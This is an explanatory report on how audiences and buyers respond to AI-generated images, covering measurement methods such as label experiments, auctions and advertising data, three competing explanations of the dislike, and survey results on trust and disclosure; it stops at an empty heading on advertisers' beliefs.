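# How the public reacts to AI-generated images, and whether buyers penalise them

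## What counts as a penalty, and how it is measured

An AI-generated image is one that a generative model produces wholly or mainly from a prompt, usually a short written description. The public has been able to make these images in seconds since 2022, and they now appear in advertisements, shop listings and social media feeds. Many people say they dislike them, and some companies have responded. Kelly (2026) reported in *Coca-Cola pivots from divisive AI-generated ads for holiday campaign* that Coca-Cola changed course in 2026 after its Christmas advertisements made with generative AI drew complaints. Whether this dislike costs sellers money is disputed, partly because researchers have measured different things and called them all bias against AI.

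"Penalty" is the broadest useful term for any fall in rating, trust, clicks, purchases or price that comes from the fact, or the belief, that a machine made the work. Because belief counts, a human illustrator whose work looks generated can suffer the penalty, and an AI-made picture that passes for a painting can escape at least part of it.

### From a prompt to a picture

Most of the image generators released to the public in 2022 use diffusion. During training, engineers add random noise to millions of captioned pictures, and the model learns to estimate the noise so that it can be removed. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, using a numerical encoding of the prompt at each step to steer the result towards pictures that fit the description. Many systems work on a compressed version of the image and expand it into pixels only at the end,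 which saves a lot of computing. OpenAI's newer GPT Image models instead build a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the prompt and the pieces already in place, much as a chatbot writes a sentence.

OpenAI presented its first DALL-E model in January 2021. The wider public began using image generators in 2022, with DALL-E 2, Midjourney (open to all from July) and Stable Diffusion (August). In March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator, the first of the GPT Image models, and within a week more than 130 million people had made over 700 million pictures with it. The models have kept changing since, with Midjourney reaching version 8.2 in July 2026 and GPT Image reaching version 2.6 that November.

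Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, trace the word "slop" to about 1400 and to Old English words for dung and slime. In the 2010s users of anonymous forums such as 4chan applied it to films they thought lazy and formulaic, and after the 2022 generators came out they began using it for AI-made images. The Star's *First came ‘spam’. Now, with AI, we’ve got ‘slop’* (2024), a syndicated New York Times article, gives a similar date for the AI sense. The word took longer to reach the press. O'Toole (2024), in *Word*, a post to a dialect society's mailing list, cites a Rolling Stone article from January 2024. Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year in 2025, according to Fortune's *The word of the year is slop, Merriam-Webster says* (2025).

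AI slop is a disparaging name for AI output that people see as careless, repetitive and mass-produced, and there is no agreed test for it. Kommers and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, give three typical features: superficial competence, far less effort than the same result would take without AI, and suitability for mass production. The programmer Simon Willison, an early promoter of the word, defines it more narrowly in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (2024), as content that is mindlessly generated and pushed on people who never asked for it. He writes that "not all AI-generated content is slop". A person who complains about slop may therefore be objecting to bad pictures, to too many pictures, or to machines making pictures at all, and a survey question that uses the word will mix these objections together.

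### Four reactions that are easy to confuse

Imagine a shopper looking at a £12 print of a harbour at dusk. At least four different things could go wrong for the seller.

- The shopper may dislike AI art in general. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, describe such an opinion as "a judgment about a category", and it need not settle what the person thinks of this print. In the large online test that they analysed, which hid the source of 50 pictures, 47% of the people most negative about AI art still chose an AI-made picture as their favourite.
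- The shopper may like the print, read a caption saying that a machine made it, and like it less. This is the label effect: the difference in judgment when the same work carries an AI-made label rather than a human-made one.
- There may be no caption, but the water is too glossy and a boat has two bows. Here the trouble is perceived artificiality, meaning how strongly a work looks AI-made to viewers, whoever in fact made it.
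- The shopper may decline to buy, or offer less.

Any of these can happen without the others. One person may rate the print lower after reading the caption but still buy it because it is cheap and fits the hallway, while another may think it lovely but refuse to buy it on principle.

The distinction also affects what a seller could do. A better generator might fix errors like the two-bowed boat but leave the label effect unchanged. Sellers could avoid the label effect by not mentioning the source, which is why people argue so much over disclosure (telling the audience that AI was used, whether by choice or because a rule requires it). If the label effect comes from perceived effort (how much time and labour a viewer believes went into a work), showing the work behind a picture might help. That explanation rests on the effort heuristic, the habit of taking the labour behind a thing as a sign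 of its quality or worth.

### Surveys and label experiments

Opinion surveys measure stated preference, which is what people say they like, would buy or would pay. They are the best way to find out how common an attitude is and who holds it, but they predict behaviour poorly because respondents give up nothing by answering, and each imagines a different picture when asked about "AI art". Revealed preference is what people choose when they have to spend money, time or attention on their choice.

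People can rate a work lower without being less willing to spend time or money on it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people a short story with either a human or an AI label. Readers rated the AI-labelled story lower, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay as much to finish it.

The standard tool for pictures is the label experiment. Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) ran a well-known example, described in The Decoder's *People like human art more than AI art*. The researchers took 30 AI-made images from the online art platform Artbreeder and randomly labelled each one "human-created" or "AI-created". In the first of two studies, 150 people rated the pictures for liking, beauty, profundity and worth. Because the labels were assigned at random, a consistent gap in the ratings must come from the labels, not the pictures.

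Such experiments give strong evidence about cause, but in a rather artificial situation. The experimenter shows every viewer a source label, whereas people scrolling through a feed often get no label or don't read it. Chen and colleagues point out that these experiments don't show how people form a belief about who made an image when nobody tells them. Participants who suspect that the "human" label is false will also shrink the measured gap.

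The measured penalty depends heavily on whether participants can compare AI and human work. In a between-person design, each participant sees only one kind of label, so one group rates a picture labelled AI-made and another rates the same picture labelled human-made. In a side-by-side design, the same person judges both kinds. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found that label effects were substantially weaker when participants did not compare human and AI work directly. It also found that people rated a picture labelled human-made as more creative if they had also seen work labelled AI-made. Part of a ratings gap can therefore come from higher ratings for human work rather than lower ratings for AI work. The side-by-side design is more realistic for a customer browsing a marketplace that labels its AI images, while the between-person design is closer to the experience of a commuter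 passing a single poster.

### Auctions with real money

Willingness to pay is the highest price a person would give for something. Researchers can ask people what that price is, which yields another stated preference, or they can have people make real payments.

*Valuing AI Art* (Heinrich et al., 2026) describes an experiment of the second sort, registered in June 2026. Each participant receives £12 and bids on ten items in turn, in a group of four. Afterwards the researchers draw one round at random, and the highest bidder in that round wins the item and pays the second-highest bid.

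The payment rule is meant to encourage people to bid exactly what an item is worth to them. Suppose a print is worth £7 to a bidder. Her best bid is £7, because her bid determines whether she wins, but the highest rival bid sets the price. If she bids £9 and the highest rival bid is £8, she wins but pays £1 more than the print is worth to her. If she bids £5 and the highest rival bid is £6, she misses a print she could have had for £6.

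Unlike Bellaiche and colleagues, the experimenters label every item truthfully. That avoids deception but creates a new problem, because the human prints and the AI prints are now different pictures. The pre-analysis plan for *Valuing AI Art* deals with this in stages:

1. Online participants estimate the chance that a human made each picture. The researchers keep only pictures whose average estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 50%.
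2. Other participants state what they would pay for each picture without knowing its source.
3. The researchers pair ten human-made pictures with ten AI-made ones (from Midjourney) of similar stated value.

If bids for the two sets then differ, the label is the most likely reason. The match can't be perfect, so a third group rates the final pictures for appeal and the analysis adjusts for those ratings.

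*Creative destruction (2026)*, an experiment with simple computer games, takes a different approach by telling only some players who designed a game before they bid. Suppose that players who don't know bid 10p more for the human-designed games, and players who do know bid 30p more. Then 10p of the 30p reflects the games themselves, and the other 20p reflects a preference for games made by people.

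Auction bids are a reliable measure of what people will pay only if the winners have to pay. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), a study of AI-generated text, used a related method in which a participant states a maximum price, the researchers draw a random price, and the participant buys if the bid is higher. But the researchers never carried out the payments, so the bids are closer to survey answers than to purchases. Even a properly enforced auction involves small sums, money that the experimenter has just handed over, and a label that is hard to miss. It also leaves out the main commercial attraction of AI-made pictures: sellers can offer them for less.

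### Live advertisements and whole markets

Advertising data come from people who don't know they are in a study. The usual measure is click-through rate, the number of clicks on an advertisement divided by the number of times it was shown. *AI in disguise*, a study of a display-advertising platform, draws on data with more than 116 million clicks from more than 16 billion showings, a rate of roughly 0.7%. When rates are this low, researchers need very large samples to detect a modest difference.

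*AI in Disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) compares "sibling" advertisements, one human-made and one AI-made. Comparing all AI-made advertisements with all human-made ones would mislead, because advertisers who adopt AI may sell different products or have smaller budgets. The common alternative is an A/B test, which shows two versions to randomly chosen viewers. It gives a cleaner answer, but Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues, presenting the same project, object that each test is a snapshot of one context.

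Live comparisons record behaviour on a larger scale than any laboratory can. But they are little use for measuring the effect of a label if viewers don't see one, and clicks don't show whether people go on to buy. It also matters which advertisements a study counts as AI-made. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* describes experiments that separated advertisements made entirely by AI from those made by human experts and then modified by AI. Only the first kind are AI-made images in the strict sense, and a study that combines the two may miss a real difference between them.

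The last design compares a whole market before and after AI-made images enter it. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a large marketplace for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses license. In December 2022 the platform announced that it would admit AI-made images if sellers labelled them, but it excluded them from certain markets (Goldberg 2026, *Generative AI & Creative Goods*). The excluded markets serve as a baseline. To take made-up figures, if sales rose by 30% where the platform allowed AI images and by 10% where it didn't, the researchers would attribute the 20-point difference to AI. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two sets of markets would have followed the same trend if the platform had not admitted AI images.

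*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) similarly used the sudden leak of an image generator. The surprise helps because buyers and artists could not adjust beforehand.

Market studies come closest to measuring whether sellers lose money. They are much weaker evidence of buyers' motives, because total sales depend not only on buyers' tastes but also on prices, the number of pictures on offer, and whether anybody noticed the label.

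### How large is a difference?

Studies use different rating scales, so researchers convert gaps into an effect size, often by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. The *Valuing AI Art* plan gives the example of a 6-point difference on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 28.89, which is an effect size of 6 ÷ 28.89, or about 0.21. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. If a label effect were 0.2 and ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating under the human label would be higher than one under the AI label about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the label had no effect.

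A small effect can be real and still vary a lot from study to study. In *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, de Rooij (2025) pooled the research on visual art and found so much unexplained variation that a general, built-in bias seemed unlikely. An average across such studies doesn't reliably predict how a particular audience will respond to a particular picture, and it can't be converted into a price.

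### Why the date of the generator matters

Perceived artificiality depends on what the software gets wrong. The Reddit users whose posts Li and Banks collected complained of merged bodies, distorted faces and a sign reading "expror" instead of "exit". Newer models produce considerably better lettering. Researchers who found that viewers penalised 2023 pictures for looking generated might find a much smaller penalty for 2026 pictures, or a penalty for other visual features that viewers have since learned to spot.

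The label effect is harder to predict. It can occur without a visible flaw, so better software won't necessarily reduce it. Many participants in early experiments had seen few AI-made pictures, and hardly any would have known the word "slop". The public has since become more familiar with AI images, which could have weakened or strengthened the effect.

A study's publication date is a poor guide to how recent its images are, because research takes time to appear. Li and Banks published in October 2026, but the newest posts they studied date from October 2025, before GPT Image 2 existed. The generator's version is a better guide, where researchers report it.

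## Three views of what audiences object to

Artists, advertisers and researchers mostly agree that many people complain about AI-made images, but they disagree about what the complaints mean. On the human-making view, people value knowing that a person made something, so learning that a machine made a picture lowers its worth to them, however good it looks. On the mostly-talk view, buyers choose by the picture and the price, and the complaints will fade. On the faults view, audiences punish particular failings, such as an artificial look or an attempt to trick them, and would accept the tool if those failings went away.

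### The human-making view

The fantasy novelist Brandon Sanderson objects to AI-made art because making a work changes the person who makes it, and generating a book or picture skips that part. In a talk described in Cal Newport's *Brandon Sanderson vs. AI Art*, he says of such art that "my stomach turns", and reaches his explanation by ruling out the usual reasons one at a time. He would still object if the models used little energy, or if companies had trained them on no copyrighted work. He doesn't mind machines replacing people in general, and is glad to have steam drills digging tunnels.

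This is a good reason for artists to keep making things, but it doesn't explain why a stranger should pay more for the result. The argument about audiences needs three premises:

1. The worth of a work depends partly on how it came about, and not only on how it looks.
2. What people value in that history is something a person put there, such as choices, labour or experience.
3. An AI-made picture has much less of it.

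The philosopher Julia Minarik defends the claim about history in *Synthetic Disenchantment* (Blog of the APA, 2025). She imagines two indistinguishable red canvases, one made by a person and one by an image generator, and compares them to a genuine banknote and a perfect counterfeit. In *Of art and artifice* (Open Forum), Nathan Murray and Elisa Tersigni use an older example from the economist Thorstein Veblen, of two spoons that look identical, one handmade by a silversmith and the other made in a factory. Most people would value the handmade spoon more once they knew which it was.

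Guanzhong Du, who co-wrote a 2023 study of label effects, calls the preference for human-made art plain prejudice in UBC Magazine's *People dislike AI art because it threatens their humanity* and urges people to learn to appreciate what AI makes. Minarik argues that the preference is "anthropocentric but not misguided", because to call a work creative is to judge what its maker did, and people can't settle that by looking at the finished surface. This disagreement hardly matters to sellers, because the preference costs them as much whether or not it is justified. Du's results matter more to them, because the bias was stronger in people who think only humans can be creative, so some customers may hold it strongly and others barely at all.

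Accounts differ on what people value. Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues suggest in *Humans versus AI* that viewers value human experience separately from a work's physical properties. Behavioral Scientist's *When Robots Paint* lists intention, effort, originality, communication and "essence". Minarik thinks that viewers appreciate a picture by working out what its maker did, and that they can imagine taking a Polaroid but not removing noise from a random pattern. The economist Alex Imas, in *Someday we will all be artists*, writes of a "humanness premium". After discovering the band Geese, Imas looked up everything about them almost at once, and the songs meant more with each detail. Murray and Tersigni emphasise sacrifice, writing that "We resent the machine because its creations cost it nothing."

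These examples are albums, poems and paintings, but hardly anybody looks up the life of the illustrator of a washing-up liquid label. The view's holders largely concede this. Murray and Tersigni say that people happily accept machine-made toasters, and Imas limits the premium to goods where the maker's identity is part of what the customer enjoys. The view is therefore strongest for work by a named artist and weakest for stock photographs and small online advertisements.

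Critics also dispute the claim that AI-made pictures lack a human contribution. Hertzmann (2018) writes in *Can Computers Create Art?*, "Computers do not create art, people using computers create art." Somebody has to write the prompt, throw away the bad results and fix the good one. De Rooij told Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, that many experiments present the AI as an independent artist, which isn't how artists use it and may provoke extra hostility. Defenders of human making can reply that a person's contribution comes in degrees. Imas admires the collage artist Chema Mendez, who has used AI for years, because Mendez makes dozens of deliberate decisions in a piece. If degree matters, the penalty should shrink as the person's share of the work grows, and participants in an experiment described by Columbia Business School did place joint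 human and AI work between all-human and all-AI work.

Companies that renounce AI imagery seem to be betting on this view. In October 2025 the American clothing brand Aerie promised not to use AI-generated people or bodies. The announcement became its most popular Instagram post, and sales that quarter were 23% higher than a year earlier. "In an industry where everything is generated, realness becomes special," says its marketing chief, Stacey McCormick, in Marketing Brew's *Aerie doubles down on its no-AI pledge in its latest campaign* (2026). The sales figure is weak evidence, because Aerie was expanding fast long before the pledge. It had grown from $225 million to $2 billion since 2010, according to Hinchliffe's *Aerie built a brand based on 'real'* (2026).

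The brands' reasons are also mixed. McCormick worries that shoppers will wonder whether the garment in the picture is the one they will receive. Dove's promise, reported in PetaPixel's *Dove Says It'll Never Use AI on Women in Its Advertisements* (2024), continues a long campaign against unrealistic images of women. L'Oréal bans realistic AI-generated faces, skin and bodies in its public communications but allows AI help with design or colour. Huxiu's *从欧莱雅到联合利华* (2026) links such rules partly to the risk that customers will accuse a beauty brand of exaggerating what its products do. These are worries about misleading people, and they support the faults view at least as well.

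### The mostly-talk view

Most of this view's holders make, test or sell advertising. Their case runs as follows:

1. The loudest critics are not typical customers.
2. Typical customers respond to the picture or the story and hardly think about the technology.
3. AI makes images much cheaper, and markets reward whoever uses it.
4. Whatever resistance is left will fade as people get used to the technology.

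Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute thinks the general public would find Coca-Cola's AI-made Christmas advertisement beautiful, while creative workers would go online to ask about training data and ethics. Pratik Thakar, who leads Coca-Cola's AI work, says that consumers "were not concerned". The research firm Magid disputes this in *Have a Coke and a… Simile?*, citing an August 2024 survey in which 38% of respondents said they did not trust AI and 36% said they did. That 38% is far larger than the share of people who work in creative jobs. But general distrust of AI may not affect how people feel about a particular advertisement.

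Advertisers prefer to look at how people respond to the advertisement itself. Islam ElDessouky, another Coca-Cola executive, told Food Dive that the 2025 version was among the company's best-testing advertisements ever, and that audiences "just look at the story that they're receiving". The testing firm System1 gave it the highest possible score and concluded, in *AI or No AI, Coke Gets the Christmas Love*, that "AI is not really the story".

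The difficulty with this view is that System1 didn't tell its panel that AI had made the 2024 version, MediaPost reports, and people can't penalise something they haven't noticed. Forrester's *Coca-Cola’s AI-Generated Holiday Ads Approach A Creative Tipping Point* infers that hiding AI's role might make such advertisements work better, but still tells brands to disclose it. System1 can point to its 2025 panel's written comments, in which a few people criticised the use of AI and the vast majority simply enjoyed the animals and the trucks. Yet System1 also thinks Coca-Cola is wise not to mention AI in the advertisement, which is hard to reconcile with the view that viewers don't care. Coca-Cola's turn in 2026 to spots showing family and friends, which Kelly reported, may also count against this view, though a company can have many reasons for changing a campaign.

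Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI* presents the boldest version of the economic premise. Zuckerberg expects that a business will soon be able to tell Meta what result it wants, connect a bank account and supply no pictures, while Meta's software makes the advertisements, chooses who sees them and measures the results. If such a system can try hundreds of pictures and keep the ones that bring in customers, it should drop AI-made images that people avoid. 404 Media's *Zuckerberg* reports that more than a million businesses were using Meta's generative AI to make over 15 million advertisements a month.

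Meta sells both the tools and the advertising space, so its optimism should be discounted somewhat. Businesses might also use AI widely even if buyers penalise it, because the savings can exceed the lost sales. Tim DeStefano, a policy scholar at Georgetown's Center for Business and Public Policy quoted in *AI and Advertising*, expects initial scepticism but also much cheaper commercials. If, to use made-up figures, a conventional advertisement costs £10,000 to produce and brings in £100,000, while an AI-made one costs £500 and brings in 5% less, the seller loses £5,000 in income but saves £9,500 in costs. A million businesses could be using AI for this reason. *Creative destruction* provides better support for the optimistic view. Its participants preferred AI-designed games even when the researchers made clear that no human had helped, though this result for simple games may not apply to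 pictures.

### The comparison with early photography

The prediction that resistance will fade relies heavily on the history of photography after 1839, when the first commercially practical processes appeared. On seeing one of Louis Daguerre's pictures, the painter Paul Delaroche supposedly declared that painting was dead, although Imas notes doubts about the quotation. In an 1859 essay, the poet Charles Baudelaire called photography "art's most mortal enemy" and a refuge for painters too lazy to finish their studies. *Dream machine* (2026) compares the essay with recent attacks on AI.

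Hertzmann describes decades of argument over whether photography could be art. Many people thought that a mechanical process couldn't produce art. Others accepted photographs only as an aid to painters, and a few expected photography to become painting's equal. From about 1885, photographers in a movement called Pictorialism tried to win the argument by posing scenes carefully and reworking the images in the darkroom, often with a soft haze borrowed from painting. In 1910 a gallery in Buffalo held the first photography exhibition at an American art museum, and New York's Museum of Modern Art opened a photography department in 1940. Hertzmann predicts that AI tools will gain acceptance in the same way. De Rooij, who found weaker bias among younger participants, also suspects that the resistance is "transitional rather than permanent".

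The best historical support for the mostly-talk view is that cheap, accurate photographs sold in large numbers while writers were still denouncing them. Paris alone had produced about 100,000 daguerreotypes by 1849, according to *Dream machine*, and by 1861 some 33,000 Parisians made their living from photography and its supplies. Tourists who had once bought etchings of Roman ruins were buying photographs of them by 1850.

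The same history fits the human-making view in other respects. Museums accepted photography after photographers showed how much of the picture was their own work. Painters, meanwhile, turned to things a camera couldn't do, which Imas takes as a sign that people had always valued expression.

The parallel with photography is also loose. A buyer in 1850 could usually tell a photograph from a painting, whereas an AI-made picture can pass for either. A reader commenting on Imas's essay objects that photography automated only depiction, while AI also automates drafting, style and technical finish. De Rooij's age pattern comes from comparing people of different ages, not from following the same people over time, so it can't show whether anyone's attitude has softened. Even if the parallel holds, 71 years passed between Daguerre and the Buffalo exhibition, which is too long to help a company planning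 next year's campaign.

### The faults view

In 2023 Coca-Cola invited fans to make pictures from its branding with an image generator, on a platform called Create Real Magic, and people enjoyed it. In 2025 the company's AI-made Christmas film met with mockery. Chang-Won Choi and Robert Magee set out to explain such differences in a study described in the University of Mississippi's *Ole Miss Study Explores Why Some AI Ads Fail While Others Succeed* (2026). Put as an argument, the faults view comes to this:

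1. Reactions to AI-made images vary too much for a dislike of machines to explain them.
2. The bad reactions follow particular faults.
3. Makers can remove those faults and still use AI.

The two Coca-Cola campaigns are weak evidence for the claim about variation, because they differ in many other ways. People who used Create Real Magic had chosen to play with an image generator, and they weren't comparing the result with a Christmas advertisement they had loved since childhood. Choi attributes the different reactions to how well AI matches the theme of the campaign. On this account, audiences can see why a company needs AI to give thousands of fans a picture each, but not why it needs AI for animation that human designers could have made. De Rooij's finding that label effects differ widely between experiments is consistent with this explanation, but also with several others.

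Holders of the view name four main faults:

- An artificial look. Magee refers to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at something almost human. A consultant quoted by Marketing-Interactive called Coca-Cola's 2024 advertisement synthetic and slightly jarring.
- Carelessness. Choi says that viewers may feel a marketer took a "shortcut". McGraw Hill's *AI Slop Backfires in Ads* (2026), on advertisements by Valentino and McDonald's, adds that people link synthetic visuals with low effort even when the company insists that humans worked on them.
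- Deception. A generated picture of a hungry child can leave people feeling tricked. McCormick's 17-year-old daughter, shopping online for a prom dress, noticed the same model in the same pose in ten dresses and couldn't tell whether the dress was real.
- A poor fit with the message. One critic quoted by the Daily Dot complained that a company known for celebrating human connection was "bragging about not using actual humans to tell their story".

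Viewers may, however, find faults because they already believe a machine made the picture. The Substack writer glasshalftrue describes a social media post that passed off one of Monet's *Water Lilies* as AI-generated. People replied that the reflections were just noise, that the picture had no focal point and that it lacked "the mess of humanity". A defender of the faults view could answer that the replies came from people eager to find flaws. Glasshalftrue, an amateur artist, by contrast, saw nothing wrong with the picture and didn't comment. The episode suggests that belief can make viewers see faults, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

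Some of the faults are also hard to separate from the fact that a machine made the image. A dress that doesn't match its photograph is a problem whoever made the image. The case of the hungry child is less clear, because a child actor isn't hungry either. Magee's explanation is that people stop to reflect that machines don't feel, which brings the faults view very close to the human-making view.

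Coca-Cola's team has acted as though better craft would solve the problem. Thakar told critics that the craftsmanship in 2025 was "ten times better" than the year before, according to FOODbible, and Jason Zada, whose studio worked on the film, says the best compliment is that a video "doesn't look like AI". People still complained. Choi would say that polish can't make up for the lack of a good reason to use AI, and that marketers should start with the idea and then ask whether it needs AI. This is sensible advice, but it makes the theory hard to test, since anyone can call the fit poor after an advertisement has failed. To test it fairly, researchers would have to identify the fault before the public reacts.

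### Where the views part

Four disagreements matter most for the evidence:

- whether knowing that a machine made a faultless picture is enough to lower its worth
- whether dislike carries over from what people say to what they click on and buy
- whether better generators will shrink the penalty, as the faults view implies, or leave most of it in place
- whether disclosure creates the penalty or, by preventing a sense of deception, reduces it.

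All three views predict that people will judge an unlabelled picture on its merits if it passes for human work, so high scores from viewers who didn't know about the AI do little to show which view is right. The most useful test is a well-made picture that is honestly labelled as AI-generated and offered for real money. The table assumes that buyers could instead choose a human-made picture of similar appeal at the same price.

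| Case | Human-making view | Mostly-talk view | Faults view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled AI-made picture | Lower ratings, even with no visible flaw | Some lower ratings when researchers ask, little change in behaviour, and less of both over time | Little or no penalty if the picture is well made, honest and suited to its purpose |
| Unlabelled picture that looks human-made | No penalty until viewers learn the source, then a fall | No penalty, and little change if the source comes out | No penalty at first, but anger later if viewers feel tricked |
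| Unlabelled picture that looks AI-made | A penalty because viewers infer a machine, even if they are wrong | Complaints online, with clicks and sales depending on appeal and price | A penalty for the look itself, whoever made the picture |
| Purchase with real money, source known | Lower bids, especially for art by a named artist | Equal bids, with the AI-made picture winning if it is cheaper | Lower bids only where buyers see a fault or doubt what they will receive |

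## What people say in surveys

In most large surveys from 2025 and 2026, more people object to AI-made images than welcome them, and many others say it makes no difference. The proportions depend on what the picture is for, where the respondents live and how the pollster words the question. In Britain alone, the share giving a negative answer ranges from about 20% to 78%.

### Paintings and other pictures

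The strongest survey on art is Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, based on interviews with 5,023 American adults in June 2025. The centre is a non-profit funded mainly by the Pew Charitable Trusts. It recruits people from a random sample of home addresses, so its results describe the adult population better than polls of online volunteers.

Pew asked people to imagine seeing "a painting you really like" and later finding out that AI had made it, and to say whether they would like it more, like it less or not change their views. About half (49%) said they would like it less, and 48% said their views would not change. Respondents were in effect predicting their own label effect, and almost half predicted none. The share who said they would like the work less was 38% for a song and 56% for a news article.

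A harsher question drew more negative answers. In *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, Béchard and Kreiman asked 150 Americans to name their favourite work of art, which could be a novel or a film, and then to suppose that AI had made it with no human involved. About 62% said they would like it less, and 32% said their feelings wouldn't change. The exact figures deserve little weight because the sample was small and came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A more useful question was whether people who use AI to make art are artists. Of those surveyed, 42% said yes, but only if they give the AI significant guidance, while 13% said yes without conditions and 31% said no. Many people who dislike fully automated art are evidently willing to credit human direction.

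Attitudes also depend on the format of the content and, more strongly, on its purpose. For *Trust in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), a report by Meltwater, which sells media-monitoring software to brands, YouGov surveyed 9,869 adults in seven countries in February and March 2026. Overall, 38% were comfortable with AI creating images and 52% were uncomfortable, while for video the figures were 31% and 57%. Generative AI was acceptable to 47% in product advertising, but to only 28% in influencer marketing and 21% in news reporting.

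The market research company Ipsos (2025) found a similar pattern in its AI Monitor, an online survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. On average, 71% preferred human-made pictures for news stories, compared with 62% for television and online video advertisements. People seem to object most when a picture serves as evidence that something happened. That fits the faults view, in which deception is a separate offence from using a machine.

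### Advertising

In the largest recent American survey on AI in advertising, Gallup and Bentley University interviewed 3,270 US adults from 4 to 11 May 2026. Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026) reports that 49% viewed businesses' use of AI to create advertisements negatively, 19% viewed it positively and 32% were neutral.

The same people were more lenient about particular uses. With clear disclosure, 75% would accept AI that helps employees to brainstorm or draft an advertisement, and 53% would accept AI that creates the final text, images or video. But 62% called it unacceptable to create people or voices with AI, even if the business discloses it. These answers suggest that an AI-made picture of a sofa would bother fewer people than one of a woman sitting on it. They also show that someone can dislike a practice and still find it acceptable, so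 a headline figure for dislike doesn't measure how many people find the practice unacceptable.

British attitudes to AI-generated people are at least as hostile. YouGov's *Half of Britons have seen AI-generated actors in ads* reports a poll of 2,012 UK adults on 6 and 7 July 2026, in which 78% said they would trust a brand less if it used AI-generated actors. Acceptance again depended on purpose, with 45% finding AI actors acceptable for humour, 23% for demonstrating a product and 6% for promoting health claims.

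### Who objects most

Young adults were the most critical age group in the surveys on paintings, advertising and actors. In the Pew survey, 66% of Americans under 30 said they would like the painting less, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. In Gallup's survey on advertising, 66% of 18- to 29-year-olds were negative. The share fell to 51% among people aged 30 to 44 and 38% among those aged 45 to 59, then rose to 46% among those aged 60 and over. The gap was only 9 points in YouGov's poll on actors, where 83% of 18- to 34-year-olds and 74% of over-55s said they would trust the brand less.

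General hostility to AI does not explain young people's answers well. In Meltwater's seven countries, 45% of 18- to 24-year-olds were excited about a future with more generative AI, compared with 31% of people aged 55 and over. Young people may instead notice AI-made pictures more often, or believe they do. In the youngest group, 80% thought they could spot AI-generated content, twice the share in the oldest group. The survey answers are hard to reconcile with de Rooij's finding that bias in label experiments was weaker among younger participants.

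In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April 2026 survey of 1,082 Americans, 31% of the subset asked about images said they had used AI to create or edit them, and 37% said they would not consider it. In a Gallup survey, 19% said they view AI-made advertising positively. Unless the two samples differ greatly, some people who use AI to create or edit images don't view such advertising positively.

Views in the United States also differ by race and party. Pew found that 54% of White adults would like the painting less, compared with 49% of Asian, 40% of Hispanic and 34% of Black adults. In the Gallup survey, 59% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans viewed AI-made advertising negatively.

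The differences between countries are even larger. Ipsos asked whether wider use of AI for "creating images or video used in advertising" would make people trust the companies involved more, less or the same.

| Country | Trust more | Trust less |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 72% | 8% |
| Indonesia | 72% | 11% |
| Japan | 21% | 20% |
| United States | 19% | 38% |
| Great Britain | 19% | 44% |
| Australia | 17% | 48% |
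| 30-country average | 30% | 31% |

The average is evenly balanced, but people in parts of South-East Asia are enthusiastic, while those in most of the English-speaking world are distrustful. Ipsos counts every country equally, whatever its population. Its Thai and Indonesian samples are more urban, educated or affluent than those countries as a whole, so part of the gap may reflect who answered.

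### Is the dislike growing?

Surveys that repeated the same question have produced conflicting results. Ipsos (2026) asked Americans in July 2025 and July 2026 whom they trusted to create advertising content, allowing more than one answer. The share choosing AI rose from 24% to 31%, while the share choosing humans barely changed, from 43% to 44%.

Over roughly the same period, general opinion of AI worsened. According to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, nearly four in ten American adults told Gallup in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Gallup says attitudes had been improving for two years before this, and that the reversal was especially strong among young adults.

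Both trends could be real, since someone may think AI is getting better at producing a competent advertisement while growing more worried about jobs. Neither question measures whether people like the resulting picture, so the figures are little help in judging the mostly-talk view's prediction that resistance will fade. They do count against any simple version of that view in which familiarity alone brings approval.

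### The demand for labels

Ipsos' *AI Ads Are Good Enough*, a report on an advertising test with Syracuse University, includes the much-quoted figure that 79% of people want companies to disclose their use of AI. The figure comes from the 30-country survey of spring 2025, not the advertising test. People were agreeing that "Products and services using artificial intelligence should have to disclose that use", which could apply to a bank's lending software as well as a poster. Agreement was 79% in the United States, 82% in Great Britain, 91% in Indonesia and 66% in Japan.

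More direct questions produce equally high figures. In the Meltwater survey, 86% said it was important to state explicitly when generative AI had created content. YouGov found that 94% of Britons wanted companies to disclose AI actors. In YouGov's *What do the public think of AI-written articles*, a February 2026 poll of 2,014 British adults, 79% wanted news publishers to disclose AI-made visuals.

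Demand for labels is clearly widespread, but it doesn't show what people would do on seeing one. Meltwater's results suggest that a seller could lose trust whether or not it discloses its use of AI. While 59% said they would trust a brand less if it didn't disclose this, 32% said they would trust a brand less simply for knowing that AI had generated its content (15% would trust it more). In addition, 63% said misleading content would reduce their trust, and 49% said the same of AI replacing human creators entirely. These answers offer support for both the human-making view and the faults view.

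One industry survey did ask about buying. BriefGlance's *IAB Launches AI Transparency Framework to Bridge Advertiser-Consumer Trust Gap* reports that 73% of young American consumers said clear disclosure would either make them more likely to buy or have no impact. This combined figure may sound more encouraging than it is, because "no impact" could account for most of it. It implies that at most 27% said disclosure would make them less likely to buy.

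### What advertisers believe

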